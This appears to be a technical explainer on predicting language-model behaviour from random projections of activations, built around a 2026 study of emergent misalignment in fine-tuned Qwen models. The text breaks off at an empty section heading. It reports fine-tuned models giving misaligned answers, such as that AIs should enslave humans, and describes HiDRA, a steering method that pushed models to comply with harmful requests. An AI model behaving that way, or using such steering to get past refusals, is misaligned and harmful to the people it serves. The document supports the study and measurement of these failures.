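# Random projections of model activations as features for predicting behaviour

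## Activations, behaviour scores and random directions

A random projection turns a long list of numbers into a short one. Each number in the short list is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the long list, with randomly generated weights. Computer scientists have long used random projections to shrink large datasets, and statisticians have also adopted them for regressions with very many variables.

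Some researchers now apply it to language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. For every word it processes, a language model computes thousands of intermediate numbers that carry information about how it will respond. Researchers project these numbers onto a small number of random directions and fit a regression that predicts some aspect of the model's behaviour, such as how harmful its answers will be. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used 150 random directions in this way to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave broadly. The directions were not chosen for any connection to harm, so it is not obvious why the method should predict anything, or what a successful prediction means.

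### Recording an activation

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from that vector and adds its output back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) writes one layer's update as r(ℓ+1) = r(ℓ) + Δ(ℓ), where r(ℓ) is the vector that reaches layer ℓ and Δ(ℓ) is what that layer adds.

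An activation is the residual-stream vector at a given layer and token, or an average of such vectors over tokens. It has d coordinates, where d is the model's width. Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers (*Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, 2024) and a width of 5,120 (*Reviser*, 2026). A 20-token prompt therefore produces 64 × 20 = 1,280 vectors, or about 6.6 million numbers. The analyst usually chooses one layer instead of regressing on all of these numbers, then reduces that layer's token vectors to one vector per prompt.

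*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) describes the trade-offs between several ways of reducing a prompt's token activations to one vector. The vector at the last prompt token can draw on the whole prompt, because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, but it is a summary from a single position. The mean over all prompt tokens weights them equally, so it dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry. Taking the maximum of each coordinate keeps such signals but is more sensitive to outliers. In the paper's task, detecting environmental, social and governance topics in financial sentences, the last token worked best for environmental topics and the maximum worked best for social and governance topics. The choice therefore has to be tested, and a result for one kind of activation may not hold for another.

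### Predicting a behaviour score

The regression predicts a behaviour score, which is a measured outcome with one value per prompt. Zhang and colleagues had the model answer each question 50 or 100 times, had a second language model rate the harmlessness of every answer from 0 to 100, and averaged the ratings. These scores are noisy. One of their models, after training on insecure code, averaged 77.8 on a question about its wishes, with a standard deviation of 32.3. The standard error of that average is about 3.2 points with 100 answers and about 4.6 with 50, and no predictor can account for this sampling error.

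A probe is a small model that predicts something from a language model's activations. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) stresses that the language model stays frozen and the probe only reads its activations. Most probes are linear, meaning the prediction is a constant plus a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. The simplest probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) applies one weight vector to each token's activation and averages the results. This is equivalent to averaging the activations first and then applying the weights, because both steps are linear.

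Linear regression finds the weights, in its simplest form by least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors on the available examples. The usual measure of success is R², which equals 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations of the scores from their mean. According to the documentation of scikit-learn's *r2_score*, a widely used implementation, a perfect model gets 1, a model that always predicts the mean gets 0, and a model that does worse than that gets a negative value.

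R² depends on which examples go into that formula. In-sample R², computed on the examples used to set the weights, does not fall when the analyst adds variables, even useless ones. James and colleagues (2023) explain in the textbook chapter *Linear Model Selection and Regularization* that once there are more variables than examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data with zero error, and they typically predict new cases very badly. This is called overfitting, and it happens because the weights have adapted to chance patterns in the training examples.

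A made-up case shows it at the smallest possible scale. Three prompts have two features each, x₁ and x₂, and a harmlessness score:

- x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, score 81
- x₁ = −2, x₂ = 0, score 70
- x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, score 89

Least squares on both features gives the prediction 80 + 5x₁ + 4x₂, which is exactly right for all three prompts. For a new prompt with x₁ = 1, x₂ = −2 and a true score of 86, the formula predicts 77. For another with x₁ = −1, x₂ = 2 and a true score of 74, it predicts 83. The predictions put the two new prompts in the wrong order because the weight on x₂ was fitted to noise.

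| Fit | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | R², three training prompts | R², two new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, x₁ only | 5 | none | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Least squares, both | 5 | 4 | 1.00 | −1.25 |
| Ridge, both | 2.5 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Lasso, both | 3.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The last two rows use the standard remedies, ridge regression and lasso. Ridge regression adds to the squared errors a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which pulls all the weights towards zero. Lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values instead, which sets many weights to exactly zero. The table uses a penalty multiplier of 6 for ridge and 18 for lasso. Both methods fit the training prompts worse and the new prompts better than least squares does with the same two features. The example favours lasso because the new scores depend on x₁ alone.

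An analyst with a single dataset has to hold back some of its prompts to serve as new ones. In five-fold cross-validation, the analyst splits the examples into five parts, fits the weights on four, predicts the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been predicted. The R² of those predictions is the cross-validated R². It is a reliable estimate only if the fit uses no information about the held-out part, which is easy to get wrong. Hazenoot and colleagues rescale the activations of their probes separately within each fold for this reason. For one of their baselines, they chose the penalty strength using the same folds on which they report performance, and they note that this slightly overstates the baseline's performance.

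### Projecting onto random directions

An activation a has d coordinates. The analyst chooses a number of directions k, much smaller than d, and fills a matrix R of k rows and d columns with independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Each row is a random direction. The product Ra is a list of k numbers, each of which is the inner product of a with one row, computed by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The analyst applies the same R to every activation, including the held-out ones, and regresses the behaviour score on these k numbers instead of the original d coordinates.

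A case with d = 4 and k = 2 fits on a page. Suppose that the random draws came out as

- first direction: (0.4, −1.2, 0.3, 0.8)
- second direction: (−0.7, 0.9, 1.1, −0.2)

The activation (2, 1, 0, −1) projects to 0.8 − 1.2 + 0 − 0.8 = −1.2 on the first direction and −1.4 + 0.9 + 0 + 0.2 = −0.3 on the second. The activation (0, 1, 2, 1) projects to 0.2 and 2.9. If the regression fits a constant of 80 and weights of 5 and 2, it predicts a score of 73.4 for the first activation and 86.8 for the second.

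The two weights define a linear probe on the original four coordinates. Five times the first direction plus twice the second is (0.6, −4.2, 3.7, 3.6), and taking the dot product of this vector with each of the two activations gives the same predictions. For any d and k, regression on random projections is a linear probe whose weight vector must be a linear combination of the k random directions, so the analyst searches only a k-dimensional subspace of the possible probes.

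The toy case also shows how that restriction can lose information. The activations (3, 2, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 0, −1) both project to −1.2 and −0.3, so the regression must predict the same score for both, whatever its weights. If the model behaves differently on those two prompts, the projections contain no information that could predict the difference.

Papers differ in the details of the projection, mostly with little effect. Slawski (2017), in *On Principal Components Regression, Random Projections, and Column Subsampling*, draws the entries with variance 1/k, but the scale doesn't affect least-squares predictions because the weights absorb it. *Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?* (2026) makes the random directions perpendicular and of unit length, which also leaves least-squares predictions unchanged because the new directions span the same subspace. Both choices somewhat change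 a ridge or lasso fit. Zhang and colleagues depart further by squaring each of their 150 inner products before fitting a lasso.

*Random Projections For Large-Scale Regression* (Thanei, Heinze and Meinshausen, 2017) distinguishes compressing variables, which is the operation described above, from compressing examples, a different method with a similar name. Compressing examples replaces a large number of examples with a smaller number of random mixtures of them and keeps every variable. It helps when there are too many examples, but researchers who study activations more often have too few.

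### Other ways to get a short list

Principal component analysis also produces k directions, but it computes them from the activations. The first is the direction along which the recorded activations vary most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variance perpendicular to the first, and so on. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reduces activations of width 2,304 to their top 200 components before measuring the accuracy of its probes. It gives the reason that the width far exceeds the number of training examples, but the same appendix lists 10,000 examples per concept. The usual objection to principal components, which Slawski repeats, is that the outcome may depend on a discarded direction in which the data vary little.

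Supervised directions also use the outcomes. The main probes in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* are supervised directions, calculated by subtracting the average activation of examples that lack a concept from the average activation of examples that show it. One such direction can replace many random ones because it is chosen using the labels, but it can be misleading if there are few examples.

The method that takes the least computation is to keep a random subset of the coordinates and drop the others. This is similar to random projection, but it is more likely to miss a signal concentrated in a few coordinates. If a single coordinate out of 5,120 carried the signal, a random choice of 150 would include it only about 3% of the time, while every Gaussian direction mixes in a little of every coordinate. The success of a subset can also depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues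 point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that one could rotate it, along with all the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behaviour. Such a rotation would not change the statistical properties of a Gaussian projection, but it could change how much of the signal a subset of coordinates captures.

### The reasons people give

One reason to project activations onto random directions is to have fewer features than examples. Zhang and colleagues fit their regressions on two question sets, one with 320 questions and one with 1,414. The full activations have 5,120 dimensions, so least squares on them would fit either set perfectly and the fit would be meaningless. The 150 projected features are fewer than the questions in either set. Slawski argues more generally that reducing k, the number of random directions, lowers the variance of the fitted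 predictions but raises their bias, because the best available probe may lie outside the span of those directions. Thanei and colleagues likewise note that the method remains usable when variables greatly outnumber examples, provided that k is small enough, but that the k weights have no interpretation in terms of the original variables.

Saving computation and storage is an even more common reason for projecting. According to Thanei and colleagues, least squares on n examples and d variables takes on the order of nd² operations. Going from 5,120 variables to 150 cuts that figure by a factor of more than 1,000, or about 33 if the projection itself is included. For 1,414 prompts, the stored table shrinks from 7.2 million numbers to 212,100. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) uses projection because its algorithm must repeatedly estimate and invert covariance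 matrices. It cites the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about how well random projections preserve distances. *Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?* keeps just 64 numbers per activation to reduce computation and improve numerical stability, and notes that it is not claiming the activations are intrinsically 64-dimensional. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) uses 30,000 random directions to save computation and memory when predicting brain responses from vision networks. In the one network for which it varied the number of directions, predictions matched those from the unprojected features at roughly 30,000 to 50,000.

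The remaining advantage of random directions is that they are chosen without using the outcomes. An analyst who searches for the features that best match the scores can overfit before running any regression, and drawing the directions at random prevents this. Principal components have the same advantage, since they are also computed without the scores. The protection does not extend to k, the number of directions. Thanei and colleagues observe that in practice one would typically choose k by cross-validation, which uses the outcomes. Zhang and colleagues give no reason for using random directions, or for using 150 of them.

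## A 2026 study: predicting misalignment from 150 random directions

Researchers first described emergent misalignment in a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned, or trained further, to write insecure code. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version gave misaligned answers 20% of the time when asked selected questions unrelated to coding, while the original model gave none. One such answer was that AIs should enslave humans.

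The effect varies widely between questions. Betley and colleagues found it stronger when the required answer format resembled the training examples. Zhang and colleagues put 24 questions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming version of Qwen2.5, before and after training it on insecure code. Before training, the answers to every question averaged at least 97 out of 100 for harmlessness. Afterwards, the averages ranged from 73.7 for a question about making money quickly to almost 100 for one in which the user complains of boredom. The original model's answers did little to predict which questions would score lower after training, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether its activations were better predictors.

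### Predicting scores from the model before fine-tuning

The 24 questions are too few for a regression on activations, so Zhang and colleagues used larger question sets, in three setups:

- Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, fine-tuned on risky financial advice and scored on 1,414 general user questions
- Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, fine-tuned on risky financial advice and scored on 320 questions from a harmfulness benchmark
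- Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, fine-tuned on insecure code and scored on the same 320 questions

The general questions are synthetic, and a few are deliberately ambiguous, such as a request to review a draft with no draft attached. All three setups used LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

For each question, Zhang and colleagues ran the prompt through the model as it was before fine-tuning and recorded the activations at layer 64, the last layer. They reduced these to one vector per prompt, either by taking the last prompt token or by averaging over all prompt tokens. They then projected each vector onto 150 random directions, squared the results, and fitted a lasso to predict the harmlessness score of the fine-tuned model's answers to each question. They did this for both the instruct model, which they fine-tuned, and the pretrained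 model behind it, which has only learned to continue text. This gave twelve regressions, one for each combination of three setups, two models and two ways of reducing the tokens.

The activations come from before the fine-tuning, so they can't contain any trace of it, but the regression weights do depend on it. To fit them, an analyst has to fine-tune the model, then sample and grade its answers to most of the questions. The lasso can then predict the scores for the remaining questions. The method has therefore predicted how an already fine-tuned model behaves on new questions, but not the effect of a fine-tuning run that nobody has carried out.

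### Results

The cross-validated R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.52. The table also gives the root mean squared error (RMSE), which measures the typical error in points on the 100-point score, and the RMSE of always predicting the mean.

| Fine-tuning data and questions | Prompt vector | R², pretrained | R², instruct | RMSE, mean only | RMSE, pretrained | RMSE, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, general | Last token | 0.41 | 0.39 | 26.5 | 20.2 | 20.6 |
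| Finance, general | Average | 0.44 | 0.44 | 26.5 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| Finance, harmfulness | Last token | 0.46 | 0.49 | 24.1 | 17.5 | 17.1 |
| Finance, harmfulness | Average | 0.48 | 0.52 | 24.1 | 17.1 | 16.4 |
| Code, harmfulness | Last token | 0.32 | 0.38 | 24.0 | 19.4 | 18.6 |
| Code, harmfulness | Average | 0.27 | 0.22 | 24.0 | 20.2 | 20.8 |

The RMSE was 3.2 to 7.6 points lower than that of always predicting the mean, a reduction of about an eighth in the worst case and about a third in the best. Even with an R² of 0.52, predictions can still be off by 16 points for a typical question.

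Sampling noise in the scores accounts for very little of the remaining error. With 50 answers, a question as variable as the one about the model's wishes has an average with a standard error of 4.6 points. Even if every question's average were that noisy, noise would make up less than 4% of the variance across questions, and a perfect predictor could reach an R² of about 0.96. Most of the lasso's remaining error comes from real differences between questions that the 150 features either don't contain or don't present in a form the lasso can use.

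The two setups with 320 questions share a starting model and prompts, so the activations are the same and only the scores differ. The activations predict the scores of the model trained on financial advice better (R² of 0.46 to 0.52) than those of the model trained on insecure code (0.22 to 0.38). The average prompt vector predicts better for financial advice and the last-token vector for insecure code, but this difference is less certain. For the instruct model and insecure code, the 95% interval for R² is 0.29 to 0.47 with the last token and 0.10 to 0.34 with the average, so the two overlap.

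The pretrained model's activations did about as well as the instruct model's, with an average R² of 0.39 against 0.41. This suggests that most of the predictive information was available before Alibaba trained the model to follow instructions. That would be the case if, for example, the lasso relied largely on each question's topic.

Zhang and colleagues also refitted each lasso on shuffled scores 200 times, and no shuffled fit did as well as the real one. The p-value is 1/201, or 0.00498, in all twelve cases, which is the smallest value that 200 shuffles can produce. The results are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but this test doesn't show what the lasso's predictions rely on.

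The study describes the predictive power as "moderate" and the statistical significance as strong. It lists several limitations: the analysis covered one layer at a time, LoRA was the only fine-tuning method tested, and this part of the work used a single model family.

The choice of layer may matter. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned bad behaviour under an explicit instruction to misbehave. Training this way tends to keep the behaviour from appearing without the instruction, and they measured which other instructions brought it back. For emergent misalignment, activations were most informative at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-7B and layer 32 of Qwen2.5-14B, well before the last layer. For writing in capital letters, the best layers were close to the output. Kwon and colleagues chose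 each layer by its observed correlation with the behaviour, which inflates the result somewhat, but the pattern suggests that layer 64 may not have been the best choice. They also compared activations with measures of the prompt text alone, a baseline missing from Zhang and colleagues' tables.

### Random directions or random activations

Zhang and colleagues write that they used "150 random activations" in the main text of their paper, but "150 random directions" in the appendix and in their slides for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). These wordings describe different procedures. The second is more likely to be right, since it appears twice and fits the verb "project".

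Taken literally, a random activation is the activation of a randomly chosen prompt. Projecting another prompt's activation onto it measures how similar the two activations are. Unlike random directions, sampled activations depend on the data and tend to lie along the directions in which activations vary most.

Let xᵢ be the coordinate of an activation's deviation from the mean along principal component i, and let λᵢ be its variance. The inner product with a Gaussian direction g is the sum of gᵢxᵢ over all components. Each gᵢ has variance 1, so component i contributes λᵢ to the variance of the sum. If the direction is instead the deviation y of another sampled activation, the terms are yᵢxᵢ and yᵢ has variance λᵢ, so component i contributes λᵢ². A component with ten times the variance of another therefore contributes ten times as much to the variance of a Gaussian projection, and a hundred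 times as much to the variance of a projection onto a sampled activation.

Sampled activations would also share the mean activation, making the 150 features resemble one another, whereas independent Gaussian directions in 5,120 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If the 150 activations came from the 320 benchmark prompts, almost half of those prompts would have helped define the features, including some held out for cross-validation. This would not leak any scores, but the features would be better suited to those prompts than to new ones.

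If the directions were Gaussian, the study is evidence that directions chosen without any knowledge of the data are enough to predict misalignment, but if they were sampled activations, some of the success could be due to their dependence on the data. The rest of this discussion assumes the directions were Gaussian.

### What squaring does to a projection

The features are squares because Zhang and colleagues measure the variance that each direction captures, which for a single activation is the square of the inner product. Regressing on these squares gives a quadratic probe, rather than the linear probe that raw projections would give, because the prediction is a constant plus a weighted sum of terms (a·g)², each of which expands into products of pairs of coordinates.

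An obvious worry is the loss of sign. Projections of 3 and −3 both become 9, so if prompts on one side of a direction lead to harmful answers and prompts on the other side to harmless ones, the square can't tell them apart. How serious this is depends on where the activations are centred. Write an activation as a = m + x, where m is the mean activation over all prompts and x is the deviation of one prompt from that mean. Then

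(a·g)² = (m·g)² + 2(m·g)(x·g) + (x·g)²

The first term is the same for every prompt, so the regression's constant absorbs it. The second is linear in x and keeps its sign. The third is the square of the deviation's projection, which discards the sign.

If m·g is large compared with x·g, the linear term dominates. For example, if m·g = 10, two prompts with x·g = 1 and x·g = −1 have features of (10 + 1)² = 121 and (10 − 1)² = 81, so the prompt with the larger x·g has a clearly larger feature. If m·g = 0, both features equal 1.

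It is possible to say how large the mean has to be. Let c stand for m·g, and suppose that x·g varies across prompts as a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The linear term then has variance 4c²s², the squared term has variance 2s⁴, and the two are uncorrelated. The linear share of the feature's variance is therefore

2c² / (2c² + s²)

This is zero when c = 0, about 67% when c = s, and about 95% when c = 3s. c differs between directions because m·g is a random number with standard deviation |m|, the length of the mean vector. For example, if |m| were five times s, and s were about the same for every direction, c would be small enough in about 11% of directions (17 out of 150) for the squared term to have more variance than the linear one. The remaining features would be mostly linear, and a lasso on them would behave much like a lasso on raw projections.

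Subtracting the mean activation before projecting makes m zero, so each feature loses the sign of the deviation. If the behaviour score rises steadily along some direction and the deviations are symmetric around zero, the squares are uncorrelated with the score and a regression on them can't predict it. The R² values of 0.22 to 0.52 imply either that the mean is large enough to preserve a linear signal, or that the scores depend on something the squares can capture by themselves, such as a prompt's distance from the average in either direction. A fit on the raw projections would help to separate these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues' tables include only the squares.

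The squares also depend on the activation's length, so doubling a vector without changing its direction quadruples all 150 features. Over random draws of g with variance 1 per coordinate, the average of (a·g)² is |a|², so the mean of the 150 features estimates the squared length, with a typical error of √(2/150), or about 12%. A lasso that gave every direction the same weight would predict from this estimate alone.

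The length of an averaged activation might help predict misalignment partly because it reflects the length of the prompt. Token vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, so longer prompts may have shorter averages. For example, if the token vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the average over 4 tokens has length 0.5 and the average over 25 tokens has length 0.2. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that lengthening the evaluation prompts substantially shifts measured misalignment in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Prompt length could therefore explain some of the predictive power, but it is unlikely to be the main source, because the last-token vectors involve no averaging and did about as well overall. Dividing each square by |a|² would remove the dependence on the activation's length and leave only its direction.

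### The similarity measure behind the squares

We can also see what the squares retain by asking when two prompts have similar features. If we multiply the features of two activations a and b for the same direction g, and average the product over random draws of g, we get a kernel, a formula for the similarity of two examples. With ridge regression, the features affect the predictions only through such similarities.

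For raw projections the average of (a·g)(b·g) is a·b, the ordinary inner product. For squares, let u = a·g and v = b·g. Both are normal with mean zero. Their variances are |a|² and |b|², and their covariance is a·b. Now split v into a part that follows u and a part that is independent of it:

v = βu + w, where β = (a·b)/|a|²

The independent part w has variance |b|² − (a·b)²/|a|². Squaring v and multiplying by u² gives β²u⁴ + 2βu³w + u²w². Taking the averages one at a time:

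- A normal variable's fourth power averages three times its squared variance, so u⁴ averages 3|a|⁴ and the first term averages 3(a·b)².
- The middle term averages zero, because w is independent of u and has mean zero.
- The last term averages the product of the two variances, which is |a|²|b|² − (a·b)².

The sum is

|a|²|b|² + 2(a·b)²

This is a quadratic kernel. Its first part depends only on the lengths of the two activations, and its second part depends on the angle between them only through a square, so replacing a with −a doesn't change the similarity. For vectors of length 1, the similarity is 3 if they point in the same or opposite directions and 1 if they are perpendicular. The linear kernel gives 1, −1 and 0 in those three cases.

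The formula also includes the near-linear case. If a = m + x and b = m + y, where m is the mean and x and y are deviations from it, expanding 2(a·b)² gives several terms, including 4|m|²(x·y). This term is the linear kernel for the deviations, scaled by the squared length of the mean, and it preserves their signs.

With only 150 directions, the kernel is a rough approximation. For unit vectors, the average over 150 draws has a standard error of about 0.8 where the kernel's value is 3 and about 0.23 where it is 1. A quadratic function of 5,120 coordinates can involve 13,109,760 distinct products of coordinates, and 150 weights can represent very few of these functions. Lasso also depends on the individual features, not just the similarities, since it keeps some directions and drops others. The kernel therefore describes the kind of information the squares contain, but not how much of it a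 particular lasso will use.

### Projecting up in order to steer

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, introduces HiDRA, a method for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. HiDRA combines random directions with a nonlinear function that keeps the sign. It projects activations up to 8,192 or 16,384 numbers, whereas Zhang and colleagues reduce 5,120 numbers to 150.

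HiDRA maps the activation into a larger space by multiplying it by a Gaussian random matrix. It then applies LeakyReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones, for example to 0.7 times their size. Next it adds a steering vector, which is the difference in this space between the average activation for prompts that show the target behaviour and the average for prompts that do not. It then reverses the LeakyReLU and maps the result back to the original width, and the model continues from the altered activation.

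The method uses a nonlinear step because two groups of prompts can have the same average and still differ. If one group has projections of 1 and −1 along some direction and the other has 3 and −3, both average zero, so comparing averages can't separate them. The absolute values average 1 and 3, and the squares average 1 and 9, so either separates the groups. LeakyReLU with a slope of 0.7 maps a projection t to 0.85t + 0.15|t|, which is mostly the raw projection plus a little of its absolute value. Pham and colleagues show that its kernel likewise splits into a linear part and a remainder, and that the remainder detects differences in spread when these are large enough relative to the difference in averages.

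This is the best case for squared features too, since they can detect differences that no linear probe on the same activations would find. But a square could not replace the LeakyReLU in HiDRA, because Pham and colleagues' method has to map the altered vector back to a unique activation, and squaring discards the sign needed to do that. A regression can still use squared features because they only have to correlate with the outcome.

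Their experiments give modest support to the idea that the nonlinear part is useful. They steered five models to comply with 100 harmful requests. When they steered at every token, HiDRA's success rate was 1 to 6 percentage points higher than that of steering in the original space, across the five models. When they steered only at the prompt tokens, HiDRA did slightly worse for one of the five. They also tried two slopes for HiDRA's LeakyReLU, a setting the baseline doesn't have. These experiments didn't measure prediction, so they don't show whether squares helped or hurt in the emergent-misalignment regressions.

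### Random directions as a control

Zhang and colleagues also used random directions in an analysis of how fine-tuning changes activations, but there the directions explained almost nothing. For each prompt, they subtracted the activation before fine-tuning from the activation after it to get the shift caused by fine-tuning. They computed the principal components of the shifts for the training prompts and used those components to reconstruct the shifts for the evaluation questions. With 128 components and last-token activations, the reconstructed and actual shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction.

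Some questions' shifts were easier to reconstruct than others. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the easier ones came from questions whose activations already resembled those of the training prompts before fine-tuning. To test this, they took the top 128 principal components of the training prompts' original activations. They subtracted the training prompts' mean from each question's activation, then calculated the length of the part in the space spanned by these components as a fraction of the total length. They fitted a curve to predict reconstruction quality from this fraction. As a control, they repeated the calculation with 128 random directions instead.

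| Layer | Prompt vector | R², training-prompt components | R², random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Last token | 83.9% | 3.4% |
| 32 | Average | 24.6% | 9.0% |
| 64 | Last token | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| 64 | Average | 17.7% | 1.0% |

Overlap with the training prompts predicts how a question's activation will shift, but overlap with the control, an arbitrary space of the same size, does not. This relationship is strong only at layer 32 with the last token and is much weaker in the other three rows.

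In their abstract on the ICML website, Zhang and colleagues write that this overlap with the training prompts' principal components could explain the alignment scores after fine-tuning, and they don't mention random directions. In the full paper, however, the overlap explains the similarity of the shifts, and the lasso on random directions predicts the scores. Readers who know only the abstract could easily attribute the R² values of up to 0.52 to the overlap instead of the random directions.

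Random directions predict harmlessness scores fairly well but hardly predict the quality of a reconstruction at all. These results are not directly comparable because the outcomes are different. The control would also be expected to fail for a mathematical reason, because it compresses 128 projections into a single number that is nearly the same for every prompt.

A random 128-dimensional space contains, on average, 128/5,120 or 2.5% of a vector's squared length, which corresponds to √0.025 or about 0.16 of its length. In so many dimensions this fraction varies little, and for any given activation about 95% of random spaces give a value between 0.14 and 0.18. A predictor that barely changes from one question to the next is unlikely to explain why the questions differ. The training-prompt components vary more, because some questions resemble the training prompts much more than others do.

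The lasso, by contrast, takes 150 separate numbers and can give each its own positive or negative weight. Suppose one prompt has squared projections of 9 and 1 on two directions, and another has 1 and 9. Both sum to 10, so a pooled measure cannot distinguish them. A regression with weights of 1 and −1 on the two directions gives 8 for the first prompt and −8 for the second.

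## Why random directions can keep predictive information

Regression on 150 random projections searches only a small, randomly chosen part of the possible linear probes. The usual explanation of why this can still work is that random projection approximately preserves the distances between activations, and a map that preserves distances also preserves inner products. A linear prediction is the inner product of an activation with a weight vector, so by this reasoning a regression on the projections should predict about as well as one on the full activations.

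Theorems show that random projections approximately preserve distances and inner products, but with 150 directions they allow errors too large to guarantee that predictive information is kept. Whether a projection keeps a signal depends mostly on how much the activations vary along the direction that carries it.

### What the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees

The theorem about distances is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, named after two mathematicians. Dasgupta and Gupta (2002), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, prove the following version. Take n points in a space of any dimension and a tolerance ε between 0 and 1. If

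k ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

then there is a map f into k dimensions such that, for every pair of points u and v,

(1 − ε)|u − v|² ≤ |f(u) − f(v)|² ≤ (1 + ε)|u − v|²

The original number of dimensions, d, does not appear in the condition. The map is a projection onto a random k-dimensional subspace, followed by a rescaling. The proof has three steps:

- On average, projecting the difference u − v onto k random dimensions out of d leaves k/d of its squared length. The map therefore multiplies squared lengths by d/k to compensate.
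- The result is usually close to its average, because it adds up many small random contributions. If k meets the condition, the squared length comes out too high by more than ε with probability at most 1/n², and too low by more than ε with probability at most 1/n².
- There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Their failure probabilities add up to at most 1 − 1/n, so a random projection preserves every distance at once with probability at least 1/n.

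A probability of 1/n is enough to prove that a suitable map exists, and an analyst could find one by drawing about n projections and checking each. An analyst who draws only one projection would need a larger k to be confident of the same tolerance.

With 150 directions, the lemma guarantees very little. For the 320 points in the smaller question set in Zhang and colleagues' study, the smallest ε it allows is about 0.83, so a squared distance of 100 could become anything between 17 and 183 after projection. For the 1,414 points in the larger set, the lemma needs at least 175 directions to give any guarantee with ε below 1. Keeping squared distances within 10% would take 4,945 directions for 320 points and 6,218 for 1,414 points, which is more than the width of the model.

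Random projection preserves most distances much more accurately than the lemma guarantees. A squared distance is a squared length, so with Gaussian directions its typical error for a given pair is again √(2/k), or about 11.5% for k = 150. The 320 prompts form 51,040 pairs, and on average only one of them has its squared distance stretched by more than about 55%. The lemma's bound is looser because it has to hold for every pair in any set of points.

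Preserving distances is neither sufficient nor necessary for a regression to work. Suppose one coordinate of the activations has a variance of 1,000,000 and all the others together have a variance of 7,100. Keeping only that coordinate would preserve about 70% of the squared distances to within 5%, but lose any signal in the others. Conversely, suppose the activations all lie in a 20-dimensional subspace. Twenty random directions then keep everything a linear probe could use, as explained below, although they typically change a squared distance by 32%.

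### Inner products and margins

The step from distances to inner products is short. Kakade, in *Dimensionality Reduction and Learning*, a set of lecture notes, uses the identity

4(u·v) = |u + v|² − |u − v|²

A map that approximately preserves the two squared lengths on the right also approximately preserves the inner product on the left. However, the error in the inner product is proportional to the lengths of the vectors, not to the inner product. For two perpendicular vectors of length 1, the inner product after projection onto 150 directions has a standard deviation of 1/√150, or about 0.08, around its true value of zero.

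An error of 0.08 can be larger than the signal. Suppose that the activations have a variance of 1 in each of 5,120 perpendicular directions, and that the behaviour score depends on just one of them. Let w be a weight vector of length 1 in that direction, and let x be one activation's deviation from the mean. The signal w·x has a standard deviation of 1. The length of x is about √5,120, or 72, so projecting w and x adds an error of about 72 × 0.08, or 5.8. The error has about 34 times the variance of the signal, so the signal makes up only about 3% of the variance in the resulting predictions. The usual explanation fails here because the projection loses almost all of the signal even though it preserves inner products as well as the theorem guarantees.

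Projection does less damage when the signal is large relative to the length of the activation. For classification, the standard measure of this is the margin. A set of labelled examples has margin γ if some direction w separates the two classes and the cosine of the angle between w and every example is at least γ in absolute value. Arriaga and Vempala (2006), in *An Algorithmic Theory of Learning*, showed that problems with a large margin are easier to learn, whatever the number of coordinates. Blum (2006), in *Random Projection, Margins, Kernels, and Feature-Selection*, gives the version for random projections. If the classes have margin γ, then a number of directions on the order of

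(1/γ²) × log(1/(εδ))

is enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a separator in the projected space has a margin of γ/2 on all but a fraction ε of the examples. The number of examples doesn't appear, because the theorem lets a few of them fail, whereas the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma has to cover every pair.

The factor 1/γ² can range from very small to larger than the model's width. If the separating direction accounts for 10% of a typical activation's squared length, the cosine is about 0.32 and 1/γ² is 10. If the activations vary equally in all 5,120 directions, the separating direction accounts for about 1/5,120 of the squared length and 1/γ² is 5,120, so the theorem gives no reduction in dimension. Similarly, *Structure from Randomness* gives error bounds for classifiers trained on randomly projected data that depend on the cosines between the classifier's direction and the data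 points.

Behaviour scores are usually continuous, with no gap between two classes, so the margin theorem doesn't apply to them directly. A regression equivalent has to measure how much of the activations' variance lies in the direction of the signal.

### The activation spectrum

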